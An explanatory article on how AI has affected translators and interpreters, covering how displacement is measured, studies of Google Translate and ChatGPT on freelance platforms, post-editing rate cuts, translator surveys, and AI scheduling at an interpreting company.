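# What translators, copywriters, illustrators and voice actors show about AI's effects on society

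## How job loss to AI is measured in these occupations

Translators, copywriters, illustrators and voice actors, who sell mostly to businesses, were among the first workers whose clients turned to AI for much of what they had paid people to make. Translators had competed with free machine translation on the web since the late 1990s. Generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request, reached the other three occupations within about a year, in 2022 and early 2023. Economists, unions and legislators have since looked to these four occupations for signs of how AI will affect paid work in general.

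The size of the loss is hard to measure, partly because little of it takes the form of layoffs. Displacement is the loss of paid work or income because a buyer uses a technology instead of a person. When a client stops hiring a freelance copywriter for this reason, no employer reports a dismissal, and the copywriter may still count as employed while working for fewer clients or lower fees.

### Why these four came first

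People in all four occupations deliver their work as digital files. US translators usually receive and submit work electronically, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics profile *Interpreters and Translators*, and the same is true of work such as product descriptions, spot illustrations and voice-overs. AI systems produce the same kinds of files, so a buyer can replace a person's work with AI output without changing anything else about how the business runs.

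Clients also buy this work by the piece. *AI's first substitution*, by the spending-management software company Ramp, says freelance jobs usually consist of tasks, such as a blog post or a logo, that need little knowledge of the client's organisation. Stephany (2026), in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, argues that generative AI puts most pressure on narrow, repetitive tasks that are easy to describe clearly and compare. Economists call work commoditized when buyers treat workers as interchangeable and choose mainly on price. Where buyers already do this, they can also choose AI, at a price no person can match.

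Buyers can usually judge copy, pictures and recordings on delivery. Translations can be harder to judge because a buyer who cannot read Polish, for example, cannot tell a good Polish translation from a fluent but wrong one, and may accept the machine's version without knowing what was lost.

Many of these workers are freelancers. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, self-employed people held 65% of the 140,300 US writer and author jobs in 2025, and 28% of interpreter and translator jobs. A client can stop using a freelancer by not offering another contract, with no severance or personnel process. This makes it easy to experiment with AI. A marketing manager can try ChatGPT on one newsletter and go back to the writer the next month if the result is poor, which the manager could not do with a salaried employee.

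### The tools and their dates

Most studies of these occupations compare the time before one of these releases with the time after it.

- **April 2006:** Google puts Google Translate, a free machine translation service, on the web.
- **January 2010:** Google releases a Translate app for Android phones. An iPhone version follows in February 2011.
- **September 2016:** Google announces its move to neural machine translation, in which a neural network translates whole sentences instead of assembling them from phrases.
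- **April to August 2022:** OpenAI announces the image generator DALL·E 2 in April. Midjourney opens to the public in July and Stable Diffusion in August.
- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **January 2023:** The start-up ElevenLabs opens a public test version of its voice tools, which can clone a voice from a short recording.

A release date marks when many people could first use a tool, and the tool usually went on improving for years. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, note that ChatGPT's launch was a jump in public awareness, while the underlying models had been improving before it and improved faster afterwards. A study that stops in mid-2023 therefore measures the effect of a much weaker system than the one clients use now.

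### Tasks, occupations and exposure

An occupation is a collection of tasks. A copywriter, for example, interviews the client, studies the product, writes a draft, revises it and gets it approved. Software that writes the draft takes over one of these tasks, and its effect on the copywriter depends on who uses it. The same program can assist one copywriter, who uses it to deliver more work or deliver it sooner, and replace another, whose client uses it instead of hiring a copywriter.

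Confusing tasks with occupations has inflated estimates of how many jobs are at risk. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne scored 702 US occupations as wholes and put 47% of US employment at high risk of computerisation. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) reports that other economists, who looked at the tasks inside each occupation, put the high-risk share at between 9% and 14% across OECD countries.

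Current research mostly measures exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. The usual method, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues introduced in 2023, scores each task by whether AI could at least halve the time it takes at equal quality. A task scores 1 if a general AI system could do this directly, ½ if it would need extra software or image-handling abilities, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's exposure is the average of its task scores, weighted by importance or time. If workers in an occupation spend 40% of their time on tasks that score 1, 40% on tasks that score ½ and 20% on tasks that score 0, its exposure is 0.6. It would be 0.4 if the tasks needing extra software or image-handling abilities scored 0, and 0.8 if they scored 1.

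*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) rebuilt the measure for 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks, and most of its disagreement with the 2023 benchmark came from the class given that middle weight. It concluded that no data can settle how much weight that class should get. The paper also finds fault both with measures of what AI could do and with measures of what people actually use it for. The 2023 benchmark gave general pediatricians an exposure of 48%, which the paper treats as a possible overstatement, while records of use on one company's chatbot miss lawyers who rely on specialised legal products. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) points out that two occupations with the same average exposure can still fare quite differently if in one of them the exposed tasks form a chain, or a task that AI cannot do holds up all the others.

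Mouchel and colleagues write that exposure "is not displacement, realized adoption, or a forecast of wages". A translator and a financial analyst may have similar exposure scores even when only one has lost clients.

### Earnings as a product of three numbers

What buyers pay the people in an occupation depends on how much of the product buyers want, how much of that they give to people, and what they pay for it:

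human earnings = total volume × human share × rate

Take an invented market that begins with 100 units of work, all of it done by people, at a rate of 10 per unit.

| | Before | After | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total volume | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Human share | 100% | 40% | 0.4 |
| Rate | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Human earnings | 1,000 | 300 | 0.3 |

Although the market has grown by half, the income of the people working in it has fallen 70%, from 1,000 to 300. If the rate had stayed at 10, they would still earn 600. With 40% of the work at a rate of 5, they would need total volume to reach 500, five times its starting level, to earn 1,000 again.

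AI can change all three terms. Cheaper output may raise volume by leading buyers to want much more of it, which is how technology has often ended up adding jobs, according to a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, *AI and jobs* (2025). Buyers who use the machine directly lower the human share. The rate falls when AI lets less expert people do work that once needed specialists, because more people then compete for it. It also falls when people stay in a shrinking trade. On one freelance platform, the supply of workers fell less than demand did, and the average job drew more bids, according to *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023). A translator whom a client moves to post-editing, which means correcting a machine's draft, still counts in the human share but earns a lower rate.

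The formula also shows how honest reports on the same market can disagree. An industry body that counts words or images would report 50% growth, while a survey of rates would show a 50% fall. A count of workers could show almost any change, depending on how many leave. If 100 people each did one unit at the start and all of them stay, employment is unchanged but each now earns 3 instead of 10. If 40 leave and the other 60 do one unit each, employment is down 40% and each earns 5. Total earnings are 300 in both cases.

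### Comparing one group with another

To say that AI caused a fall in work, a researcher needs to estimate what would have happened without AI. The most common method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected group over the same period. Suppose postings for writing jobs on a freelance platform (a website such as Upwork or Fiverr where clients hire people for single tasks) drop from 100 to 70 after ChatGPT's release, while postings for video editing drop from 100 to 90. Changes affecting the whole platform presumably explain a drop of 10 in both groups. A researcher using this method would attribute the other 20 to ChatGPT.

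A difference-in-differences comparison works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the new tool. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups moved in parallel before the tool arrived. The check is useful but weak. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) stresses that parallel histories are neither necessary nor sufficient for the assumption to hold. Even if the groups moved in parallel before, something else may affect one of them just as the tool arrives.

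If the groups were already diverging before the tool's release, the method attributes that divergence to the tool. In US unemployment insurance records, Frank and colleagues found that the risk of unemployment in AI-exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, and followed the Federal Reserve's interest rates. ChatGPT's launch seemed to have a large effect when their model left out interest rates, but the effect was no longer statistically significant once rates were included. British job adverts have a similar problem. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) reports that employers advertised relatively more jobs in more exposed occupations in the late 2010s, and that this lead disappeared over the pandemic, so there is no flat baseline against which to measure the fall after ChatGPT.

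These results weaken claims about office work in general more than claims about copywriters. The unemployment records Frank and colleagues used sort people into 22 very broad groups and seldom include freelancers who lose clients. Comparing similar kinds of work, such as translation in two language pairs on the same platform, is much more convincing than comparing programmers with builders. Where no similar group exists, researchers can construct one. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) uses synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights the comparison occupations so that their combined past trend closely follows that of the exposed ones. This helps account for earlier differences in trends but does little about new shocks that affect the groups differently.

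Comparisons between occupations can also mislead when displaced workers move into the comparison group. Writers who start bidding for video work, for example, add competition there. If the outcome is the number of people working in each group, each move counts twice, as a loss in writing and a gain in video, so the measured gap overstates the net loss.

Studies that find no effect of AI on employment do not rule out job losses. American workers aged 18 to 64 report that generative AI saves them between 1.4% and 2.2% of their working hours, so even if employers turned every saved hour into job cuts, the total would be small and hard to detect. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, tested whether studies that found no clear decline could exclude that outcome. Workers save roughly 0.36 hours for each hour they spend with AI, so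 if all the saved time became lost employment, the response would be 0.36. In one of their two main re-estimates, the data were compatible with any response up to 0.39, which includes full conversion. The other was compatible with even larger responses. These bounds rest on several assumptions, including that all occupations respond alike, but in general an imprecise estimate near zero cannot exclude a good deal of displacement.

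### What each source of data leaves out

Official statistics cover the whole economy, but they are weakest for these four occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 73,900 jobs for interpreters and translators in 2025. That count includes the self-employed, but the median wage of $60,170 does not. The count also combines document translators with hospital and court interpreters, who do a quite different job. The language-industry news site Slator reported the bureau's earlier figures, 78,300 jobs in 2023 with 32% self-employed. Multiplying out gives about 53,200 employees in both years and a fall in the self-employed from roughly 25,000 to under 21,000. The two editions may not be strictly comparable, but if they are, the whole decline was among the self-employed, whose pay the median wage leaves out.

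Self-employed workers are hard to count. Abraham, Houseman and Truesdale (2026), in *The 'Missing Self-Employed'*, found that the wording of standard survey questions leads many self-employed Americans to be recorded as employees, and that counting them properly raises the self-employed share of workers by nearly 50%. The workers who are missed more often work part-time, for only one or two clients. Tax records often disagree with household surveys on both the number of independent contractors and the trend, as Houseman and Truesdale noted in an earlier working paper. The unemployment rate also leaves out the underemployed, as the think tank Equitable Growth points out, so an illustrator who has lost half of her commissions still counts as employed.

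Records from freelance platforms show changes within weeks, because clients and freelancers post, buy and complete single tasks there in the open. But Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues caution that platforms cover a small part of the labour market and mostly short individual contracts, so a translator who works through agencies, or an illustrator with regular magazine clients, may never appear in the data. A posting also doesn't prove that anyone was paid. Some of the research comes from the companies that hold the data. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), who wrote *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, work for OpenAI and Upwork, though they say that neither firm's data represents the labour market as a whole.

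Company payment records come closer to measuring substitution itself. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used Ramp's data to track what the same firms spent on seven freelance marketplaces and on OpenAI and Anthropic. Among firms that were buying from the marketplaces in early 2022, more than half spent nothing there three years later. Some of them would have stopped even without AI, as happens in any group of firms chosen because they were buying something at a given date, and firms that started buying later are not in the sample. The firms most dependent on freelancers had also been spending unusually much in late 2021, which Stevens acknowledges as a possible problem with the comparison. Stevens also treats the second quarter of 2022 as the last one before ChatGPT, which came out two months into the fourth quarter. A firm that pays a copywriter directly is not counted as a marketplace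 customer.

Professional associations are often the only bodies that ask illustrators or voice actors about lost income, but their surveys can overstate or understate the losses. Suppose an association has 10,000 members, of whom 2,000 have lost work to AI. If 30% of those 2,000 answer the questionnaire but only 10% of the others do, 600 of the 1,400 replies, or 43%, will report a loss, when the true figure is 20%. If another 1,000 members had already lost work to AI, given up the trade and let their membership lapse, even a survey that every remaining member answered would put the loss at 20%, when 3,000 of the original 11,000, or 27%, had lost work. Members may also blame AI for work they lost because a client cut its budget, or not know that a client who stopped sending work now uses a chatbot.

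Definitions can distort survey results as much as low response rates can. In 2014 a study by the Freelancers Union and Upwork counted 53 million American freelancers, while official statistics had 14.8 million self-employed people. The Economic Policy Institute's *Despite Freelancers Union/Upwork claim, freelancing is not becoming Americans' main source of income* attributes much of the gap to the study counting anyone who had done any supplemental, temporary or contract work in the past year. A survey that asks whether members have "ever" lost a job to AI will overstate losses in the same way.

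### What an early case must share with a later one

Even if the losses in these occupations are real and large, they predict losses elsewhere only to the extent that their causes are also present there. The most important cause is probably that a buyer can separate the task from the job. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that labour markets price jobs, not tasks. In what they call a weak bundle, AI can take over one task and leave a person with a narrower job. In a strong bundle, the tasks can't be handed out separately, so AI improves the work without removing the worker. Commissioning a product description is a very weak bundle. Notes from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance give radiology as an example of a strong one, because radiologists also talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases.

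In Garicano and colleagues' model, AI hurts workers in weak bundles once demand for their product is sufficiently inelastic, meaning that buyers do not want much more of it when it gets cheaper. Volume then does not rise enough to make up for the smaller human share. An occupation whose customers need a single instruction manual is therefore more exposed than one whose customers would buy five times as much at a lower price.

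Stephany calls online labour markets an early warning system for offices because they lack the long-term contracts, promotion ladders and unions that slow change. Salaried staff may follow freelancers after a delay, or they may not follow at all. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked Ramp's spending data to workforce records and found that the firms spending most on AI went on to increase employment by about 10%. Growing firms may buy more of everything, including AI. Still, the finding means that a company can drop its freelancers and hire staff in the same year, so a loss among freelancers is weak evidence about salaried jobs until someone shows that the two move together.

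The harm a mistake can do also belongs on the list. A mistranslated consent form can do far more harm than a dull blog post, even if the same program wrote both. Work where errors are minor and easy to see is a poor guide to work where they are serious and stay hidden for months.

How easily a job's tasks can be separated also depends on what AI can do. Frank and colleagues note that the length of task leading models can complete half the time has doubled about every three months since 2024. If a system can take a campaign from the brief to the finished advertisements, the client does not need to separate out one task for it. A job whose tasks are hard to separate today may therefore not stay that way, even if the job itself doesn't change.

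## Translators and interpreters

Translators have the longest record of the four occupations, because machine translation reached the public long before software that could write advertisements or imitate a voice. Engineers demonstrated it on an IBM 701 computer in 1954. Cold War interest in Russian scientific papers sustained research until 1966, when the ALPAC report cast doubt on whether it would ever work and funders cut back. The web revived machine translation, and Babel Fish offered it free online from 1997. But the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, in an essay for the Convoco foundation, dates mass adoption to 2010, when Google released its Translate app for phones and built the service into browsers such as Chrome.

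### Google Translate and the jobs that never appeared

Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*, studied how the adoption of Google Translate affected translators in the United States. They used Google search data to measure interest in the tool in 695 local labour markets. The number of translators and interpreters grew more slowly after 2010 in the places where interest grew most.

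This pattern alone could mislead. A city that takes in many immigrants may search for Google Translate more often and also hire more interpreters, which would hide job losses caused by the tool. A city whose exporters are struggling might stop hiring translators and turn to free tools for the same reason, which would make those losses look larger than they are. Frey and Llanos-Paredes therefore added an instrumental variable, something that affects Google Translate use in an area but has no other influence on translators' jobs there, and kept only the variation in use that it explains. This method relies on the assumption that the instrument has no other influence, which no data can prove. They also ran placebo regressions, which repeat the calculation where no effect should exist, so that an apparent effect would reveal a flaw. The negative relationship between Google Translate use and translators'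 jobs remained after these checks.

Each 1% rise in the use of machine translation was associated with translator employment growth 0.7 percentage points lower, according to Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a set of notes on a lecture about the research. Frey estimates that, in total, about 28,000 translator and interpreter jobs were not created between 2010 and 2023 as a result. The official count for 2023 was 78,300 jobs, so if the two figures are comparable, the occupation would be roughly a quarter smaller than it would otherwise have been. This could have happened without anyone losing a job, if agencies and employers hired fewer people each year than the growth in demand for translation would once have required.

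The national total is less certain than the local pattern. Comparing areas shows how much worse high-use areas did than low-use ones, but turning that difference into a national count requires assuming how an area without Google Translate would have fared. In addition, a translator in Denver may work mainly for clients in Boston, so search habits in Denver are a poor guide to her market. This probably makes the measured effect smaller than the true one.

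The translation software company wxrks published a set of objections, and Gomes's *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?* collects comments from its founder, Gabriel Fairman. He argues that ordinary people search for Google Translate, while companies buy most professional translation through long contracts. This is a fair criticism of the measure, but if searches are only a noisy guide to business use, the noise should make the estimated effect smaller. Fairman adds that agencies rely on networks of freelancers and rarely advertise jobs. That matters less for the headline figure, because the translator employment numbers came from the American Community Survey, a household survey, and the job adverts were used mainly to measure demand for languages. His best point is that some of the missing American jobs may exist in Brazil or Vietnam, since a US study cannot distinguish jobs lost to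 machines from jobs that moved abroad. But this would explain the result only if work moved abroad faster from the areas where people used Google Translate most.

The second half of the study concerns people who are not translators. Employers in sales, health care and education often ask for a second language, and Frey and Llanos-Paredes looked at demand for Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German in job adverts. Demand for all five grew more slowly, or fell, where people used machine translation more. Frey reports smaller declines in IT and engineering. Far more people speak a second language at work than translate for a living, so this may turn out to be the larger effect, though it is spread across many occupations.

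Other evidence from the same years shows no collapse. *Not lost in translation* (2023), an OECD working paper, followed online vacancies for language professionals in ten countries between 2015 and 2019. According to a summary by Marques (2023), *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals*, written for Lightcast, the company that supplied the data, demand had not fallen by the end of the period. In June 2024, an NPR report on Michigan Public concluded that the expected mass loss of translators' jobs had not happened. These findings are compatible with those of Frey and Llanos-Paredes, who estimate growth that did not happen, because vacancies can stay level while the occupation grows more slowly than demand for translation.

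### Freelance translators after neural translation and ChatGPT

Google Translate's switch to neural networks in 2016 and 2017 improved its translations suddenly enough for researchers to compare the months before and after. In *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal made this comparison for a large freelance platform. Human translators completed fewer jobs after the switch, both in total and per translator, and the drop was larger for analytical texts than for texts with cultural or emotional content. Their earnings fell, though prices did not change significantly, according to the research review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues.

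Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?*, ran a similar test for ChatGPT on a platform with clients and freelancers in more than 180 countries. Their comparison group was construction designers, because a chatbot could do little of their work at the time. They matched translators with designers who had similar experience, pay, ratings and numbers of past jobs, leaving 2,276 people, and compared May to October 2022 with January to October 2023. They then repeated this for web developers and several other groups.

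| Freelancers | Jobs per person | Earnings per person |
|---|---|---|
| Translation and localisation | −9% | −30% |
| Web development | +6% | +67% |
| Language tutoring and interpreting | −7% | No significant change |

Jobs for translators and construction designers followed parallel trends in the six months before ChatGPT's release. Translators' job losses then grew over time, especially after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

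The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. The estimated fall in translators' earnings shrank from 30% to 24% when the researchers added separate time trends for each market, and it was 15% when they built the comparison group differently. The data also contain many zeros: before matching, translators had no translation jobs in about four out of five monthly records. The researchers used logarithms, and zero has no logarithm, so this method requires adding a number, usually one, to every figure. A translator who goes from one job to none then changes the earnings measure far more than the jobs measure, so the gap between the 9% fall in jobs and the 30% fall in earnings does not show that rates fell.

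By the same calculation, photographers' earnings rose 177% after ChatGPT's release, an increase the chatbot is very unlikely to have caused. One possible explanation is that the construction designers used for comparison were having a bad year, which would make every other group's results look better. In that case, web developers gained less than the table shows and translators lost more.

Qiao and colleagues explain the opposite fates of translators and developers with a simple model. Let *a* be the share of a job's tasks that AI can do. AI lowers a freelancer's cost of doing one unit of work from *c* to (1 − *a*)*c*. It also shrinks the market for people, *S*(*a*), because more clients use the AI directly. If *n* identical freelancers compete and the price falls by *b* for each extra unit they supply between them, each one ends up with this much work:

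*q* = [*S*(*a*) − (1 − *a*)*c*] ÷ [*b*(*n* + 1)]

Suppose *c* is 10 and AI improves enough to do another tenth of the tasks. The freelancer saves 1 on each unit, so they gain work if the market shrinks by 0.5 at the same time, but lose work if it shrinks by 3. Qiao and colleagues assume that the market shrinks faster and faster as AI gets better, so each occupation has one inflection point. Every improvement in AI helps freelancers before that point and hurts them after it. On this view, translation had already passed its inflection point when ChatGPT came out, but web development had not.

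In support of the model, the researchers found no market in which freelancers lost work after the first version of ChatGPT and gained after GPT-4. Two releases less than four months apart are a weak test, however, and the model's results depend mostly on its assumption about how fast clients leave. The model also holds the number of freelancers fixed, when in practice people give up. Its central comparison is still useful: whether AI saves the worker more than the worker loses when clients leave. A translator whose whole job is producing the text has much less to sell once a client can get the text elsewhere.

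The fall continued beyond the period that Qiao and colleagues studied. The number of new translation projects on major online marketplaces dropped by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, according to Oxford Internet Institute data reported by the Financial Times in *How AI has de-skilled translation* (June 2026). Unlike the study's estimate, this figure has no comparison group.

### US jobs and pay up to 2026

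The Financial Times reports that the number of US interpreters and translators rose steeply until about 2010 and then barely grew, and that their pay relative to the average began to fall around the same time. In the past five years their number has declined. Translators' share of all US employment is now almost 20% below its peak, and their typical pay is consistently below the economy-wide average for the first time.

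The Bureau of Labor Statistics count fell by 5.6% between 2023 and 2025, which supports the direction of the first finding. But that fall seems to have been among the self-employed, while the Financial Times says its series covers only employees. Either most of the decline in salaried jobs came before 2023, or the two counts draw on different surveys.

Whether translators earn more than average depends on whether "average" means the mean or the median. The bureau's median pay for interpreters and translators, excluding the self-employed, was $60,170 in 2025, compared with $49,500 for all US workers in May 2024. High earners pull the economy-wide mean well above the median, so translators can earn less than the mean but more than the median. Their pay has probably declined relative to other workers' pay, but they have not become low-paid by American standards.

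### Post-editing and its arithmetic

Much of the income translators have lost has been through lower rates. For subtitles, an agency used to send a freelancer the video to translate from scratch. Now the agency runs the original through a machine translation system and sends the freelancer the result. The freelancer checks each line against the original and accepts, corrects or rewrites it. The agency pays less per word or per minute because it assumes that correcting is faster than translating.

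Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television programmes in Czech, told the Financial Times that one large agency paid $5 per minute of video before this change and $1.50 after it. At $1.50, he must subtitle 3⅓ times as much video in an hour to earn the same. Another translator, who works between Spanish, English and Estonian, said agencies in her field cut their rates per word by about half, so she needs to work about twice as fast. The table shows hourly income as a percentage of what it was before the cut.

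| Speed compared with translating from scratch | Rate cut from $5 to $1.50 | Rate cut by half |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 30% | 50% |
| 1½ times as fast | 45% | 75% |
| Twice as fast | 60% | 100% |
| 3⅓ times as fast | 100% | 167% |

A translator who can double their speed keeps the same hourly income after the smaller cut but loses 40% of it after the larger one. Even translators who work fast enough to maintain their hourly income will earn less overall if agencies don't have two or three times as much work to give them.

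It is doubtful that people can work that fast. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that careful checking means reading both texts at once and questioning each, and called it "two or three times harder than pure translation work". A person translating from scratch has to understand the original to write anything, but a person correcting a draft can read a smooth sentence without noticing that it means something else. Current systems write smooth sentences even when they are wrong. Finding such an error takes nearly as much work as translating the sentence, and the translator still has to fix it.

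Paying by the minute of video also rewards post-editors for checking less. If two post-editors each get $1.50 per minute of video, one who checks every line and finishes ten minutes of video in an hour earns $15, while one who skims and finishes 25 minutes earns $37.50. Both files look tidy, so the agency would need to pay a third translator to find out which was better. Čermoch and others told the newspaper that trying to keep their standards while racing to protect their hourly income is exhausting.

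This is probably one reason why experienced translators are leaving. Many of them told the Financial Times that they refuse post-editing, and that less skilled people take it on. Qiao and colleagues were surprised to find that experienced translators seemed more likely than newer ones to stop working on the platform after ChatGPT was released. Experienced translators have the most to lose when rates ignore skill, and some can live on work from direct clients or retire. Clients may also have dropped the more expensive freelancers first, which would look the same in the platform's records.

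Post-editing also changes what the job consists of. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with translators, describes how they have moved from whole pieces of work to fragments without context, which agencies treat as nearly finished. It cites the translation scholar Joss Moorkens, who earlier compared such work to Taylorism, the practice of breaking factory work into small, timed steps that anyone could do. The Financial Times contrasts translators with programmers, since AI took over the typing of code and left experienced developers with the design, while in translation it took over the thinking about how to convey meaning and left the proofreading.

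Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* (2023) reported that services combining a machine draft with human correction cost buyers about 40% less than ordinary translation. Translators describe larger rate cuts, though in different markets and later years. The Financial Times reports that more companies now skip the human correction because they are satisfied with the machine's version, so this combined service may be temporary.

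### What translators report

In early 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and literary translators, surveyed authors about generative AI. Of the translators who answered, 36% said they had already lost work to it, 43% said it had reduced the value of their income, and 77% expected it to reduce their future income. The survey's 787 respondents also included novelists, illustrators and other authors, so the translators' percentages are based on a smaller group. If 100 of the respondents were translators, for example, sampling error alone could put the true share who had lost work between about 27% and 45%, and that range doesn't account for differences between those who chose to answer and those who didn't.

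The best recent evidence from outside Europe comes from Quebec. For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) invited all of the roughly 2,750 members of the province's professional association to answer a long questionnaire in November and December 2025. About 18% started it and 175 people finished it, though up to 307 answered some of the questions. Of the 197 who answered whether AI had them thinking of leaving the profession, 29.4% said yes, 52.8% said no and the rest were undecided. Most agreed that their work was moving towards post-editing, and many reported losing work.

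Translators' feelings about AI in their profession were more mixed than these answers suggest. When Bowker and Rodrigues asked about them, 44% of respondents reported mixed feelings, over a quarter were positive and just over a fifth were negative. Almost half of those who gave their years of experience had worked for 21 years or more. As in other association surveys, translators who had already left are missing, and those with strong views had more reason to spend 45 minutes on the form. Of the 48 respondents in a position to supervise student placements, 27.1% were no longer willing to, and another 20.8% were less willing than before. Quebec requires a placement in the degrees that lead to certification, so fewer supervisors could eventually lead to fewer translators, regardless of demand.

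Bowker and Rodrigues also compare their results with surveys elsewhere. In Britain in 2025, 66% of respondents expected to stay in the profession for at least five more years, and post-editing made up 23.5% of their work on average. Those who did more post-editing thought their pay was less fair and felt less suited to their jobs. In France in 2022, before ChatGPT, 57% of respondents refused post-editing, and 9% were considering a new career. Translators again reported less work in the 2026 European Language Industry Survey, and there are signs that companies have become reluctant to take on interns, although the survey's analysts say they cannot yet call this a trend. The questions are worded too differently to rank the countries. All these surveys lean towards experienced, self-employed translators, and none can separate the effect of AI from a general downturn in the industry.

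Canada's federal Translation Bureau, the main employer of the country's translators, has announced that it will cut 25% of its workforce by 2030. Canada's language laws still require government documents in both English and French, so the volume of text to translate is unlikely to fall by nearly as much.

Literary translators are in a different position, at least for now. A publisher who buys a translated novel is buying the translator's prose, and readers notice when it is flat. That fits the platform evidence from 2016 and 2017, when translators of cultural and emotional texts lost less work to neural translation, though the systems were far weaker than today's. The European survey of 2026 even found business growing in entertainment, arts and culture. But translators' pay can fall even in a growing market. Subtitling is entertainment work too, and Čermoch's rate for it fell by 70%.

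### Interpreters

Interpreters translate speech as people talk, in hospitals, courts and on the phone. AI has affected them differently from translators. Qiao and colleagues found that freelance tutors and interpreters got fewer jobs, but found no significant drop in their earnings. A client cannot check an interpretation before using it, and in a court or an operating theatre a mistake can immediately harm someone in the room.

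The best-documented case of AI changing interpreters' work is at LanguageLine Solutions, a US company that provides interpreters by phone and video. Michigan Public's *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay* (2026), an NPR report, follows Yves Valerus, who interprets between Haitian Creole and English from her home in Brooklyn. In 2025 LanguageLine began using NiCE, AI-powered software that forecasts call volumes and sets schedules. Valerus started getting unpaid time off with a day's notice or less, and sometimes she came back from lunch to find no more work that day. Her income from the company fell by 18% from 2024 to 2025. Other interpreters' tax forms showed falls of between 5% and 34%. NPR first reported that one part-time interpreter had lost 70% of her income, but corrected this after her tax forms showed no fall.

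The remaining hours became harder. Interpreters used to have a minute or two between calls, and several told NPR that they now have 15 seconds. Anna Mancino, a Polish interpreter who worked at LanguageLine for eight years, said that people lose focus and start making mistakes. *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports similar accounts from interviews with half a dozen LanguageLine employees.

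The Communications Workers of America (CWA), the union trying to organise these interpreters, surveyed 245 of them between April and June 2026 for *Speaking of Safety*. Of these, 161 worked for LanguageLine and 84 were sign language interpreters at a sister company. 76% strongly disagreed that they had enough time between calls to recover, 51% felt emotionally drained every day, and 59% said they would probably look for a new job within a year. A union that is recruiting is likely to reach the unhappiest workers, so the percentages probably overstate discontent across the company. Interpreters told both NPR and Thompson about the 15-second gap, so the evidence for it does not depend on this sample.

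LanguageLine attributes the reduced hours to lower call volumes, which it blames partly on the Trump administration's policies. It has acknowledged that schedules became less predictable and says it is adjusting the software. It also says it is testing AI interpretation on routine, repetitive calls that its interpreters rarely handle, and expects this to expand its market rather than cut jobs. But 76% of the interpreters in the union's survey worried that AI would harm their job security or the quality of their jobs.

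If the company is right about the cause, machines have so far replaced few of its interpreters. But when calls dropped, the scheduling software let LanguageLine match paid hours closely to demand, so interpreters absorbed a loss that the company would once have shared. Daniel Schneider, a Harvard researcher who studies hourly work, described this to NPR as a shift of risk. On this account, AI contributed to the interpreters' lost income through scheduling rather than by translating in their place.

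### Past translations as training data

Unlike most workers facing automation, translators have the grievance that their own work helped to build the technology. Since long before ChatGPT, they have saved time with translation memories, databases that store each sentence they translate beside the original and suggest the earlier version when a similar sentence comes up. But these matched sentences are also what a developer needs to train a translation system, as *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) points out. Whoever holds the database, whether the translator, an agency or a client, can use it for that purpose.

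Post-editing creates another kind of record, which links each original sentence to the machine's translation and a professional's correction. Developers can use it to see both what the machine got wrong and how to fix it. Translators who accept half pay to correct the machine's errors may therefore also be helping to make that work unnecessary.

Translators' work also contributed to AI beyond translation. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017 and tested it on machine translation. In 2025, the International Federation of Translators called for transparency about the data that developers use and raised the question of copyright. A copyright claim would face practical obstacles because a sentence from an instruction manual may have little protection, and the client who paid for it may own the rights.

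Bowker and Rodrigues suggest that developers may suffer too. If skilled translators leave, models will have less good new text to learn from, and those that train on their own output may get worse. This is still a prediction, because models have kept improving while translators have been leaving.

### Who gains from cheap translation

The clearest gains from machine translation go to people who would never have hired a translator. Suppose a tenant receives a letter in a language she cannot read. A translation might be worth $5 to her, but a professional would charge $60, so without a machine she would leave the letter untranslated. A free machine translation makes her better off, and no translator loses work. A company that used to pay $60 for the same kind of letter and now uses the free version also gains, but a translator loses the fee, and the translation may be worse. Only the company's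 case is displacement, and nobody knows how the billions of sentences that people put through these systems divide between the two cases.

Frey expects the largest benefits to come through trade. Language barriers can cost exporters as much as trade restrictions such as tariffs, and according to Coconote's notes on the lecture, a common language increases trade between two countries by about 50%. Machine translation could let an accountant in Nairobi or a software firm in Dhaka bid for work abroad without hiring anyone to write the English. That would matter most for countries that can no longer count on factory exports to get richer. These are projections, and Frey doesn't estimate how much trade has already grown because of machine translation. The Financial Times notes that workers in poorer countries were among those who benefited from online freelance work in the 2010s, and that they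 now stand to lose it.

Cheap translation has not produced a boom in the industry either. According to Frey, US translation revenue grew 10%, from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. US consumer prices rose by more than that over the same period. Much of the extra translation was done with free tools, which add nothing to revenue.

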